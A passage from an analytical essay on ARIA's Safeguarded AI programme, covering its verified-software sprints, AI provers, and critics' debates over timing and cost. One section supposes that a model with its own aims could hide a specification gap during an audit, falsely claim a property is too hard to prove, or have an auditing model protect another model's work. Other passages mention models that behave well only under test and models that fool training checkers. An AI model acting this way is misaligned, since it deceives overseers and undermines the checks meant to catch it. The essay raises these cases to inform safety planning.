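The argument is sound within that definition, but the definition excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical side channels, such as measuring a chip's power use. Ammann put pure cyber at 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs everywhere would leave most of the losses. Attackers could also switch to the layers below the proof, such as the compiler or the processor. Manufacturers usually describe a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of prose, which can be ambiguous, so researchers often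 have to write a formal description before they can prove anything.

### Eight-week sprints

ARIA opened the £20m security call on 20 May 2026. Applicants had six weeks to write a proposal of at most five pages, and projects were due to start on 1 September. The machine-learning call that ARIA cancelled in 2025 had allowed proposals of up to 50 pages and would have taken more than six months to reach a contract.

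The call divided the work between "blue teams", which build and verify software, and one independent "red team", which attacks it. ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams with about £2.5m–£3.5m each, and to pay the red team £2m–£3m. They work in eight-week cycles:

- For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a published specification. The red team can watch throughout.
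- For one week, the red team tries to break the component, then reports every attempt and how to reproduce any success.
- In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

The pace would be unrealistic without AI. Ammann expected a typical blue team to have two to four people. In six weeks, four people do less than half a person-year of work, enough to verify about 160 lines at seL4's rate. To verify something as large as seL4 in one sprint, they would have to work almost 60 times as fast. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing, on average. Over seven sprints, that would be up to £1.4m, or nearly half of a £3m award.

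Teams are meant to start with something useful but manageable and become more ambitious as AI improves. For example, a team could start by verifying the part of an SSH server that reads incoming data and checks who is logging in. SSH is the standard way to control a server remotely, and an attacker can send it any data before logging in. The team could later verify the software that handles several sessions over one connection, and finally a complete replacement for existing SSH servers. ARIA also suggested software that keeps one customer's data separate from another's when both use the same AI service.

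The red team is there because a system can be unsafe even when its proof is valid. In the WireGuard example, the attackers might use the stolen laptop, which would expose a gap in the specification. They might persuade an administrator to approve a new device, an attack the blue team had left out of its threat model. Or they might exploit a fault in the processor, which the blue team had assumed would work correctly. The blue team would need to fix something different in each case.

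The red team has six weeks to study the system but only one week to attack it, whereas a determined government could spend years. Surviving that week is therefore much weaker evidence about anything the specification covers than the proof is, but it is some of the only evidence about what the specification leaves out.

Teams have to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for gaps too. Teams keep ownership of the software, but if a team has done nothing to sell or deploy it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release it under an open licence. This condition is sensible because verified software has to be installed to protect anyone.

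### The first awards

By December 2026, ARIA had announced eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. That is one more than the call's maximum of six blue teams and one red team.

That could put pressure on the red team. Under the call, it would handle three to five blue teams at once, all on the same schedule. If seven of the eight projects are blue teams, it has to attack seven systems in the same week or stagger the sprints. AI can help, but a rushed attack would weaken the programme's main check on its specifications.

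ARIA is still accepting applications from blue teams. It originally planned to review late applications about once a month, but now does so quarterly. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, applications for the autumn round closed on 31 October and applicants were due to hear the result on 30 November. ARIA had not confirmed the next dates and says it may make no awards in a given round. ARIA's list of open calls, *Funding*, still gives the total as £20m. Seven blue teams and a red team would cost £19.5m even at the lowest sums in the call, so further awards might need extra money.

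Late applicants would also have little time. The programme's security projects all end in November 2027, so a team that began on the original start date could complete at most eight sprints. If the next deadline is three months after the last and the review takes as long as before, a winning team could start around late March 2027 and complete four sprints.

### A shorter horizon for half the programme

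Under the original plan, a gatekeeper would first have been put to real use at the end of 2027, and most of the risk reduction would have depended on an international agreement that might restrict AI for up to 15 years. A blue team that started on time in September 2026 would by late October have had its first component attacked, five months after the call opened.

But a sprint can end before its benefits arrive, because a verified component still has to reach the people who run power stations, hospitals or phone networks. Many of them depend on old software that has to keep running. ARIA prefers components that these operators can add without redesigning the whole system. A verified gateway in front of a water company's control computers might take months to install, whereas replacing the computers could take many years.

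The tools are still meant mainly for use after the programme ends. Ammann defines success at the end of 2027 as a few credible demonstrations and a toolkit that makes them possible. She also hopes that working examples will gradually change what engineers and governments think is achievable. The sprints ARIA has added are faster than the work on these tools, and they could succeed even if nobody adopts the common modelling language, because ARIA lets blue teams use whatever AI and proof tools they like.

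### How good AI provers have become

The evidence Ammann cited in mid-2026 already looked promising. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, general-purpose models had to write a program to meet a given specification and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean.

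Ammann's letter also describes a project from early 2026 in which a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a very widely used compression library, in Lean. It then proved this theorem, where C compresses a file and D decompresses it:

D(C(x)) = x, for every file x

So a file always survives compression and decompression unchanged. This property is important, but a program that did nothing in either direction would have it too. The theorem is also limited to files that C has produced. An attacker would send D a malformed file that C could never produce, and a security team would need a separate theorem about how D handles such files.

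By October 2026, Claude's proofs about 123 libraries covered far more software than this, so finding proofs now looks like a much smaller obstacle. But a team securing a real system also has to write the specifications, which the 2025 benchmark supplied. Ammann writes in the letter that getting specifications right, and doing so for many systems, "remains genuinely hard".

Mathematicians usually agree on a statement before they try to prove it. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits on one line: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Anyone who knows the notation can confirm that this is the right theorem.

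There is no equivalent agreed definition of security for a payroll network. Specifications have therefore become the bottleneck, and faster provers have done little to increase how much software can be verified.

### Will better models make the tools redundant?

Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries weaken the case for ARIA's store. Ammann argued that proof software designed for people would limit what AI agents could do, but Claude produced these proofs almost a year before ARIA's tools were due to be finished. AI developers evidently don't need ARIA's store for very large proofs, although it might make such proofs cheaper to produce.

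Models will also improve before the store is ready. If the length of the tasks they can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be five to six times as great in September 2027 as in December 2026. By then, companies may have built similar tools with help from their own models.

But a simple calculation supports Dalrymple's view that better models make such tools more valuable. Suppose a verification project needs 90 hours to find the proofs and 10 to check them and audit the specifications. Tools that halve the time for checking and auditing would save 5% of the total. If AI became 100 times faster at finding proofs, the project would take 10.9 hours, nearly all of it for checking and auditing, and the same tools would save 46%.

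This favours the interfaces more than the store. Companies can buy more computers to do the checking, but auditing takes the time of people who understand the system, and there are few of them. General models could also help with auditing by suggesting surprising cases in an ordinary conversation, so ARIA's interfaces would have to help people find more mistakes than they would by asking a good model to criticise the specification.

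Both questions are easy to test. ARIA could have the same agents do the same verification project with and without the store, then compare the cost. It could also plant ten mistakes in a specification, give one group of engineers the new interface and another a general-purpose model, and count how many mistakes each group finds. ARIA would then know whether the tools help before spending more on maintaining them.

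Ammann has not settled who will maintain the open-source toolkit, write its documentation and set its standards after ARIA's money runs out, and even useful tools may not last without a maintainer. A shared store is also much less valuable if each AI company keeps its own.

### The assumption about steerable models

Ammann leaves open whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", meaning that people can still direct them fairly reliably. That assumption may seem unnecessary, because the approach relies on a checker that rejects false proofs no matter who wrote them.

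But the checker verifies only the proof. A model might also help a team write the specification, look for gaps in it and design the software. If the model had aims of its own, it could leave the stolen-laptop gap in the specification, fail to mention it during the audit and then supply a valid proof, which the checker would accept. It could also falsely claim that a useful property was too hard to prove, and the checker would not detect this if the team believed the model and settled for a weaker property.

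People can reduce this risk by using a different model for the audit and by having the red team examine the specification as well as the code. These measures help if the models fail independently, but much less if every leading model has learned the same bad behaviours, or if an auditing model recognises and protects another model's work.

The assumption extends three years beyond the programme's planned end because Ammann expects other people to use the tools most in those years. If models become hard to steer in 2028, some of the security work would become more valuable, especially software that confines AI agents. But that software would have to be ready before then, because people could no longer trust the models to help specify it.

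## How supporters and critics judged the timing and the cost

Nearly all outside judgments of Safeguarded AI date from before November 2025, so they concern a plan that ARIA has since partly abandoned. Some of the most damaging came from people who liked the plan. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whose 2023 post with Kolly had helped explain it to a wider audience, reviewed its progress around the start of 2025. He still thought it was the only plan that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period, and he liked that it might do so fairly democratically, but he thought it was "probably not going to happen in time".

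Segerie compared the programme with Dalrymple's 2023 roadmap and found it on track politically but not technically. Dalrymple had done much better at ARIA than expected and won the support of prominent scientists such as Bengio. Segerie counted this as almost reaching the roadmap's third stage, a joint commitment by AI companies. That seems generous, because government funding and scientists' support don't commit companies to anything.

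He also checked progress on four early research tasks. Mathematicians funded by ARIA were working on the first, the theory behind the modelling language. The second was to teach language models to write in PRISM, an existing language for modelling chance events. He thought this was no longer worth much effort because ordinary AI progress would soon give models that ability. Dalrymple gave much the same reason for cancelling the £18m award later that year. The other two tasks, using AI to guide the software that checks models and building a toy version of the method in a video game, hadn't happened.

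International coordination had proved an even bigger obstacle than Segerie thought in 2023, though he said every other plan faced it too. Ammann reached a similar conclusion in her May 2026 thesis.

### The missing prototypes

Segerie was most worried that nobody had built the video game. He thought someone should have managed it in two years if it was easy, and that people needed to know if it was hard. He also thought a game would help the public understand a method that was supposed to give them a say over acceptable risks.

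Before the programme changed course, a second reviewer of the same post, the one who doubted the robot factory, also wanted early prototypes. Most of the technical effort was then going into mathematical foundations, and logicians and category theorists were doing much of that work. The reviewer pointed out that a working prototype would surprise many people. Since ARIA wanted to change what people think is possible, a cheap prototype would have served its purpose well.

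Kolly and Segerie had called the game an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", after the mathematics of worst-case reasoning that Dalrymple favoured. A commenter who had studied that mathematics under Vanessa Kosoy for half a year said they had no idea what this could mean, and that Kosoy couldn't guess either. Another commenter suggested that it meant running the gatekeeper inside a video game, and later added that ARIA had asked for exactly this in a new funding call. ARIA did, then, eventually ask for something like the missing prototype.

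A game would have been useful, but it would have been a poor test of the step critics doubted most, because a game's rules are computer code and a team can write a world model that matches them perfectly. A water tank with a leaky valve would have been a better choice. To prove that the tank wouldn't overflow, a team would have to decide how far the valve might stick and how badly the sensor might misread. The team would then have to check whether the real tank ever did something the model ruled out. It would learn little about national grids, but it would test the whole method, from an engineer's knowledge to a proof about a physical object, at a tiny fraction of the programme's cost.

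In early 2025, a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defended the field, writing that, as far as they knew, none of its researchers had promised significant projects for 2024. Several wanted to clarify the concepts first, then build quickly once AI was better at coding and at translating ordinary mathematics into formal statements. Waiting makes sense for a large demonstration, because a project that needs ten programmers in 2024 might need one in 2026, but it makes much less sense for a small test meant to decide whether the large projects are worth funding.

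### Would AI that could help arrive too late?

The plan needed very capable AI to build the world models. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie called this its main technical crux. They thought the AI would have to be more capable than a system that could publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and that AI could start improving itself at roughly the NeurIPS level. By the time AI could build the models, they argued, the world would already need strong coordination to prevent runaway self-improvement. They warned that the plan could fail rapidly if such AI arrived sooner than expected.

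Kolly and Segerie thought a rival plan from OpenAI might be more realistic. OpenAI hoped to have AI do the research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), which seemed to require less capable AI than modelling the world would. They suggested that OpenAI's automated researchers might even come up with Dalrymple's plan. In that case, ARIA would have paid people for work that AI would soon have done anyway.

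Dickson made a related argument in the essay that Ammann answered. He accepted that AI would help with proofs, but thought the modelling and specification that come first were the hardest work. If that work needed superintelligent AI, the guarantees would come "too late". A commenter on Ammann's reply thought most of the plan needed AI so good that the plan would be "wholly irrelevant", which made it of little use to anyone who expected advanced AI soon.

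Ammann replied that people could get substantial help well before that point. She expected AI to help experts with formal models much as it already helped programmers, by suggesting additions and edits and finding cases the expert had missed. She cited WorldCoder, a system that writes a model of its surroundings as a computer program, as evidence that this ability was coming, despite little investment so far. The success rate on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems for automated provers, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. She also argued that AI able to use formal methods need not bring a sudden runaway, because similar abilities were already appearing without one.

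Nearly two years later, both have been partly right. Ammann was right that AI would become very useful for proofs without first becoming so powerful that proofs no longer mattered. If anything, she was cautious, given Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries in October 2026. Dickson was right that specifications and world models would remain difficult. Writing the specification is now the bottleneck even for software, where the world model is easiest, and the programme has not yet reported using AI to help produce a sound model of a physical system that experts could audit.

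In her reply, Ammann said the approach was for AI that is too dangerous to use directly but can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles just by thinking or simulating. For more capable AI, a world model based on known science might leave out something the AI could do. The approach is therefore useful only for a limited period. Faster AI progress leaves less time to develop the tools before that period starts and less time to use them before it ends.

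### The case for funding slow methods too

On timing, Ammann argued mainly that AI safety needs an "anytime" portfolio. An anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it, and a better one if it runs longer. She wanted the same from safety research as a whole, so that whenever dangerous AI arrives, people have the best protection feasible by then.

Preparing for uncertain AI timelines takes a mix of methods. Developers can use evals and monitoring now. Verified security software might come into wide use over several years, and gatekeepers for power grids might take a decade or more. A funder who pays only for evals will have chosen well if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but will have gained little from the extra time if it arrives in 2040.

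The argument is a good reason to fund some slow research, but it doesn't show how much to fund or whether this programme was the right choice. A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI pointed out that a portfolio also works best when its parts fail for different reasons. The gatekeeper met that standard on technical grounds. Evals could miss a model that had learned to behave well only when it suspected a test, but a correct checker would still reject that model's false proofs. However, the original plan needed rival developers to hold back for years, so politically it would have failed in much the same circumstances as a treaty or a pause.

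Some early supporters backed the plan mainly because the alternatives looked so bad. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, which praised the plan in early 2024, said researchers were very unlikely to understand how large language models work internally, make them robust against users who try to get round their safeguards, or ensure that they would behave safely in new situations. If all three efforts were going to fail, even a slow and unlikely alternative was worth funding. Nate Soares, who gave the plan qualified praise in 2023, also compared it with the alternatives. He thought it rare for anyone to have both technical hopes and a plan that might work if those hopes came true.

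Bengio's support also came before the change. He had his own research interest in the work, having proposed a cautious "Scientist AI" that would build hypotheses and reason about them. Ammann saw this as another way for AI to help with world models, by extracting possible explanations from the scientific literature. Bengio's involvement is evidence that a leading researcher took the method seriously, but it is little evidence of how soon he expected results.

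In 2024, a commenter on the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues thought an auditable world model as capable as the AI it constrained was very likely "totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour, but still called the direction roughly reasonable to explore as a highly ambitious moonshot. These views are consistent, because a funder can expect a project to fail and still think the possible benefit justifies the price.

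Ammann also argued that costs would fall over time because people could reuse the world models and specifications. Suppose a good model of a power grid costs £10m. If the operator keeps it for ten years and replaces its AI controller every two, the model costs £2m per controller. The model describes the grid, so a better AI doesn't make it obsolete. Few other safety measures have this advantage, since developers have to repeat evals for every new AI model. But someone has to pay for the grid model first, and the saving comes only if the operator is still using it years later.

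### What else the money could have done

Segerie put the programme's funding at $74m over four years. A commenter on his post wrote that Dalrymple's team seemed to be the best-funded AI safety group apart from Anthropic, "but I never hear about them". The ranking is doubtful, since much of the money went to outside teams, but the complaint about the team's low profile is fair given the amount of funding.

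The opportunity cost of the academics' time was probably small. Kolly and Segerie had seen the plan's ability to make good use of academics as a point in its favour, and a category theorist working on a modelling language would probably not have red-teamed chatbots instead. ARIA's money and Dalrymple's time could more easily have gone to other work. The clearest missed opportunity was verified software, which ARIA excluded in 2024 and prioritised in 2026.

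Ammann argued in early 2025 that securing all critical software would be a very big deal even if the method never worked for physical systems. The commenter who expected most of the plan to be irrelevant thought software security was the part worth saving. Another participant replied that better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda". A third strongly disagreed, arguing that a country or company that had built a powerful and well-behaved AI could lose its advantage if a hostile state stole a copy. That argument is the stronger one, at least where verified software protects AI systems. For a bank or a water company, the benefit is closer to general resilience, which ARIA now says it wants.

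Outsiders can't easily check ARIA's judgement. Under ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the winner of the £18m would have agreed technical milestones with ARIA and sent it "light touch" quarterly reports on progress and costs. ARIA's exemption from freedom-of-information law would have let it keep those reports private. The annual audit of ARIA's accounts only checks that the figures are right. To judge whether £18m for one new non-profit was better value than ninety prototypes at £200,000 each, people would need to know what ARIA expected from each, and it has not published a comparison.

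### Dalrymple's own change of mind

Dalrymple now disagrees with parts of the case he made for the programme in 2024. According to the Center for Humane Technology, he started his own alignment initiative in April 2026. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argued that global coordination on the safe use of AI was no longer plausible. He thought the crucial question was now whether well-aligned AI systems could recognise shared ideas of what is good and form coalitions to defend against harmful systems. He had lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5%.

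He gave his reason in *Dialogue*, a written debate about whether there is an idea of goodness that AI systems could discover for themselves. He still thought an AI could in principle be a brilliant strategist with no morals. But he said that in practice the most efficient way for an AI to gain strategic ability was to learn almost all human concepts and find more coherent versions of them, which made alignment "much much easier" than he had thought. This was partly a return to an old opinion. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he recalled writing 14 years earlier that he wasn't worried about AI risk. He had later retracted those comments and was now tempted to take back the retraction.

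Dalrymple has changed his mind about the time available, the chance of an agreement and the difficulty of alignment. All three changes reduce the value of the 2024 plan. The gatekeeper is more likely to be late if there is less time, and developers have less reason to use it without an agreement. If alignment is easier, there is also less danger for it to prevent. ARIA has given the first two as reasons for changing the programme, but not the third.

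If he is right about alignment, part of ARIA's money went on protection against a danger smaller than he believed. That wouldn't make the spending a mistake, just as fire insurance isn't a mistake when the house doesn't burn down. He may also be wrong. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. According to a summary by Tom Reed, Irving thought AI companies' alignment plans might work but saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working beyond human-level AI. Anyone who agrees with Irving has a strong reason to want protection that doesn't depend on trusting the model, provided it is ready by about 2028 or 2029.

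The Cognitive Revolution reported that Dalrymple still considers verified products and proof infrastructure essential. He is also concerned about AI systems that learn bad habits in training by fooling the program that checks their work. In the interview ARIA published in November 2025, he had argued that a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because the AI has to show that its answer is correct in every case. Proof tools could therefore help train better-behaved AI, which is closer to his new work than running a power grid.

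### An illustrative calculation

The dispute over timing is easier to judge with numbers. The ones below are invented to show how the argument works, and none of them comes from ARIA or its critics. The value of each plan is:

value = chance of success × benefit if fully in place × share in place when transformative AI arrives

| Assumption | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| What has to succeed | Gatekeepers and an international agreement | Verified security software that people install |
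| Chance of success | 5% | 40% |
| Benefit if fully in place | 100 points | 10 points |
| Protection begins | Start of 2030 | Start of 2027 |
| Fully in place | Start of 2038 | Start of 2037 |

The 2024 plan is unlikely to work, but it would prevent much more harm than the 2026 plan, which is more likely to work. The calculation starts the 2024 plan in 2030 because ARIA's research was due to end in late 2027 and it allows two years for negotiations. For the 2026 plan, protection grows steadily over the ten years the security software takes to spread. If transformative AI arrives at the start of 2032, for example, the software has had five of those ten years, so its value is 0.4 × 10 × 0.5 = 2 points.

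| Transformative AI arrives | 2024 plan | 2024 plan if AI can help only in the last two years | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2032 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2040 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

On these numbers, the 2024 plan is worthless if transformative AI arrives in 2028 and is better than the 2026 plan only if it arrives after about 2035. The 2026 plan does better in the 2028 case, but still not well, because one year is very little time to replace old software.

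The middle column shows the critics' argument that the plan needs AI so capable that it would come too late. If only near-human AI can build the world models, and it appears two years before transformative AI, then a later date for transformative AI also delays the plan's start. The plan gains no time, and only a quarter of the protection is ready when transformative AI arrives. For the 2024 plan to match the 2026 plan in 2040, the near-human AI would have to arrive at least 6.4 years before transformative AI. Much of the disagreement between Ammann and her critics is about the length of this gap.

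The second reviewer reported disagreeing with Dalrymple about whether AI systems built before mid-2024 could run a fully autonomous Tesla factory for a year at more than a tenth of its normal productivity. The reviewer was very sceptical, but Dalrymple was much more optimistic about getting useful work out of models like GPT-4. If Dalrymple was right, the modelling could start with AI models too weak to be dangerous, and the gap would be long.

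We can also use the calculation to check whether ARIA should have changed its mind. Suppose that in 2024 someone gave a 20% chance to arrival in 2028, 30% to 2032 and 50% to 2040. Without the critics' restriction, the 2024 plan is worth 2.9 points on average and the 2026 plan 2.7. If the same person now gives 50% to 2028, 30% to 2032 and 20% to 2040, the 2024 plan is worth 1.4 points and the 2026 plan 1.6. A change in timelines is therefore enough to reverse the choice, but the margins are small. If the 2024 plan's chance of success had been 4% instead of 5%, it would have been worth less than the 2026 plan even under the 2024 forecast.

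The calculation counts only protection that exists on the day transformative AI arrives. This undervalues the slower plan, since a gatekeeper that is two years late could still be useful if the dangerous period lasts ten. It also treats the plans as separate, although both use the tooling strand. ARIA kept that strand, so it didn't have to give up all of the slower plan to pursue the faster one.

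### Good management or a mistimed bet?

ARIA presented the change as good management, saying in November 2025 that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged and that only the path had changed. There is a good case for this view, because ARIA made the bet when many people expected slower progress, released the money in stages, and withdrew from the most doubtful stages before any team had a contract. The 2026 plan would also have been much harder to carry out in 2024, when AI provers were far weaker. If the 2026 plan had had a 10% chance of success in 2024 instead of 40%, its average value on the 2024 timelines would have been 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the original plan, or 1.0 for the original plan under the critics' restriction.

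But the claim that the programme's vision is unchanged is hard to accept in full. ARIA has kept the method but changed its reason for using it, as the programme no longer relies on the international agreement that was supposed to provide most of the risk reduction.

The other reading is that the bet was mistimed from the start. The best evidence is a 2023 post, proofread by Dalrymple, in which Kolly and Segerie warned about what would happen if AI progressed faster than expected. ARIA still gave its strands no dates for general AI progress, put theory before prototypes, and excluded the kind of application that could have shown results soonest. ARIA could have avoided these mistakes without an accurate forecast, because a small prototype or an early software project would have been useful however quickly AI improved.

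Both readings are partly right because they are about different decisions. ARIA handled the cancellation of the £18m award well, but it ordered its work poorly in 2024, even given what people knew then. How much harm that did depends on whether the early theory proves useful. Ammann hopes a growing community will build on the toolkit after 2027, while the new security teams can choose whatever AI and proof tools they like. If they choose ARIA's, the theory will have given them a head start. If they manage with general-purpose models and existing proof software, the programme will have spent its first two years preparing for applications it no longer puts first.
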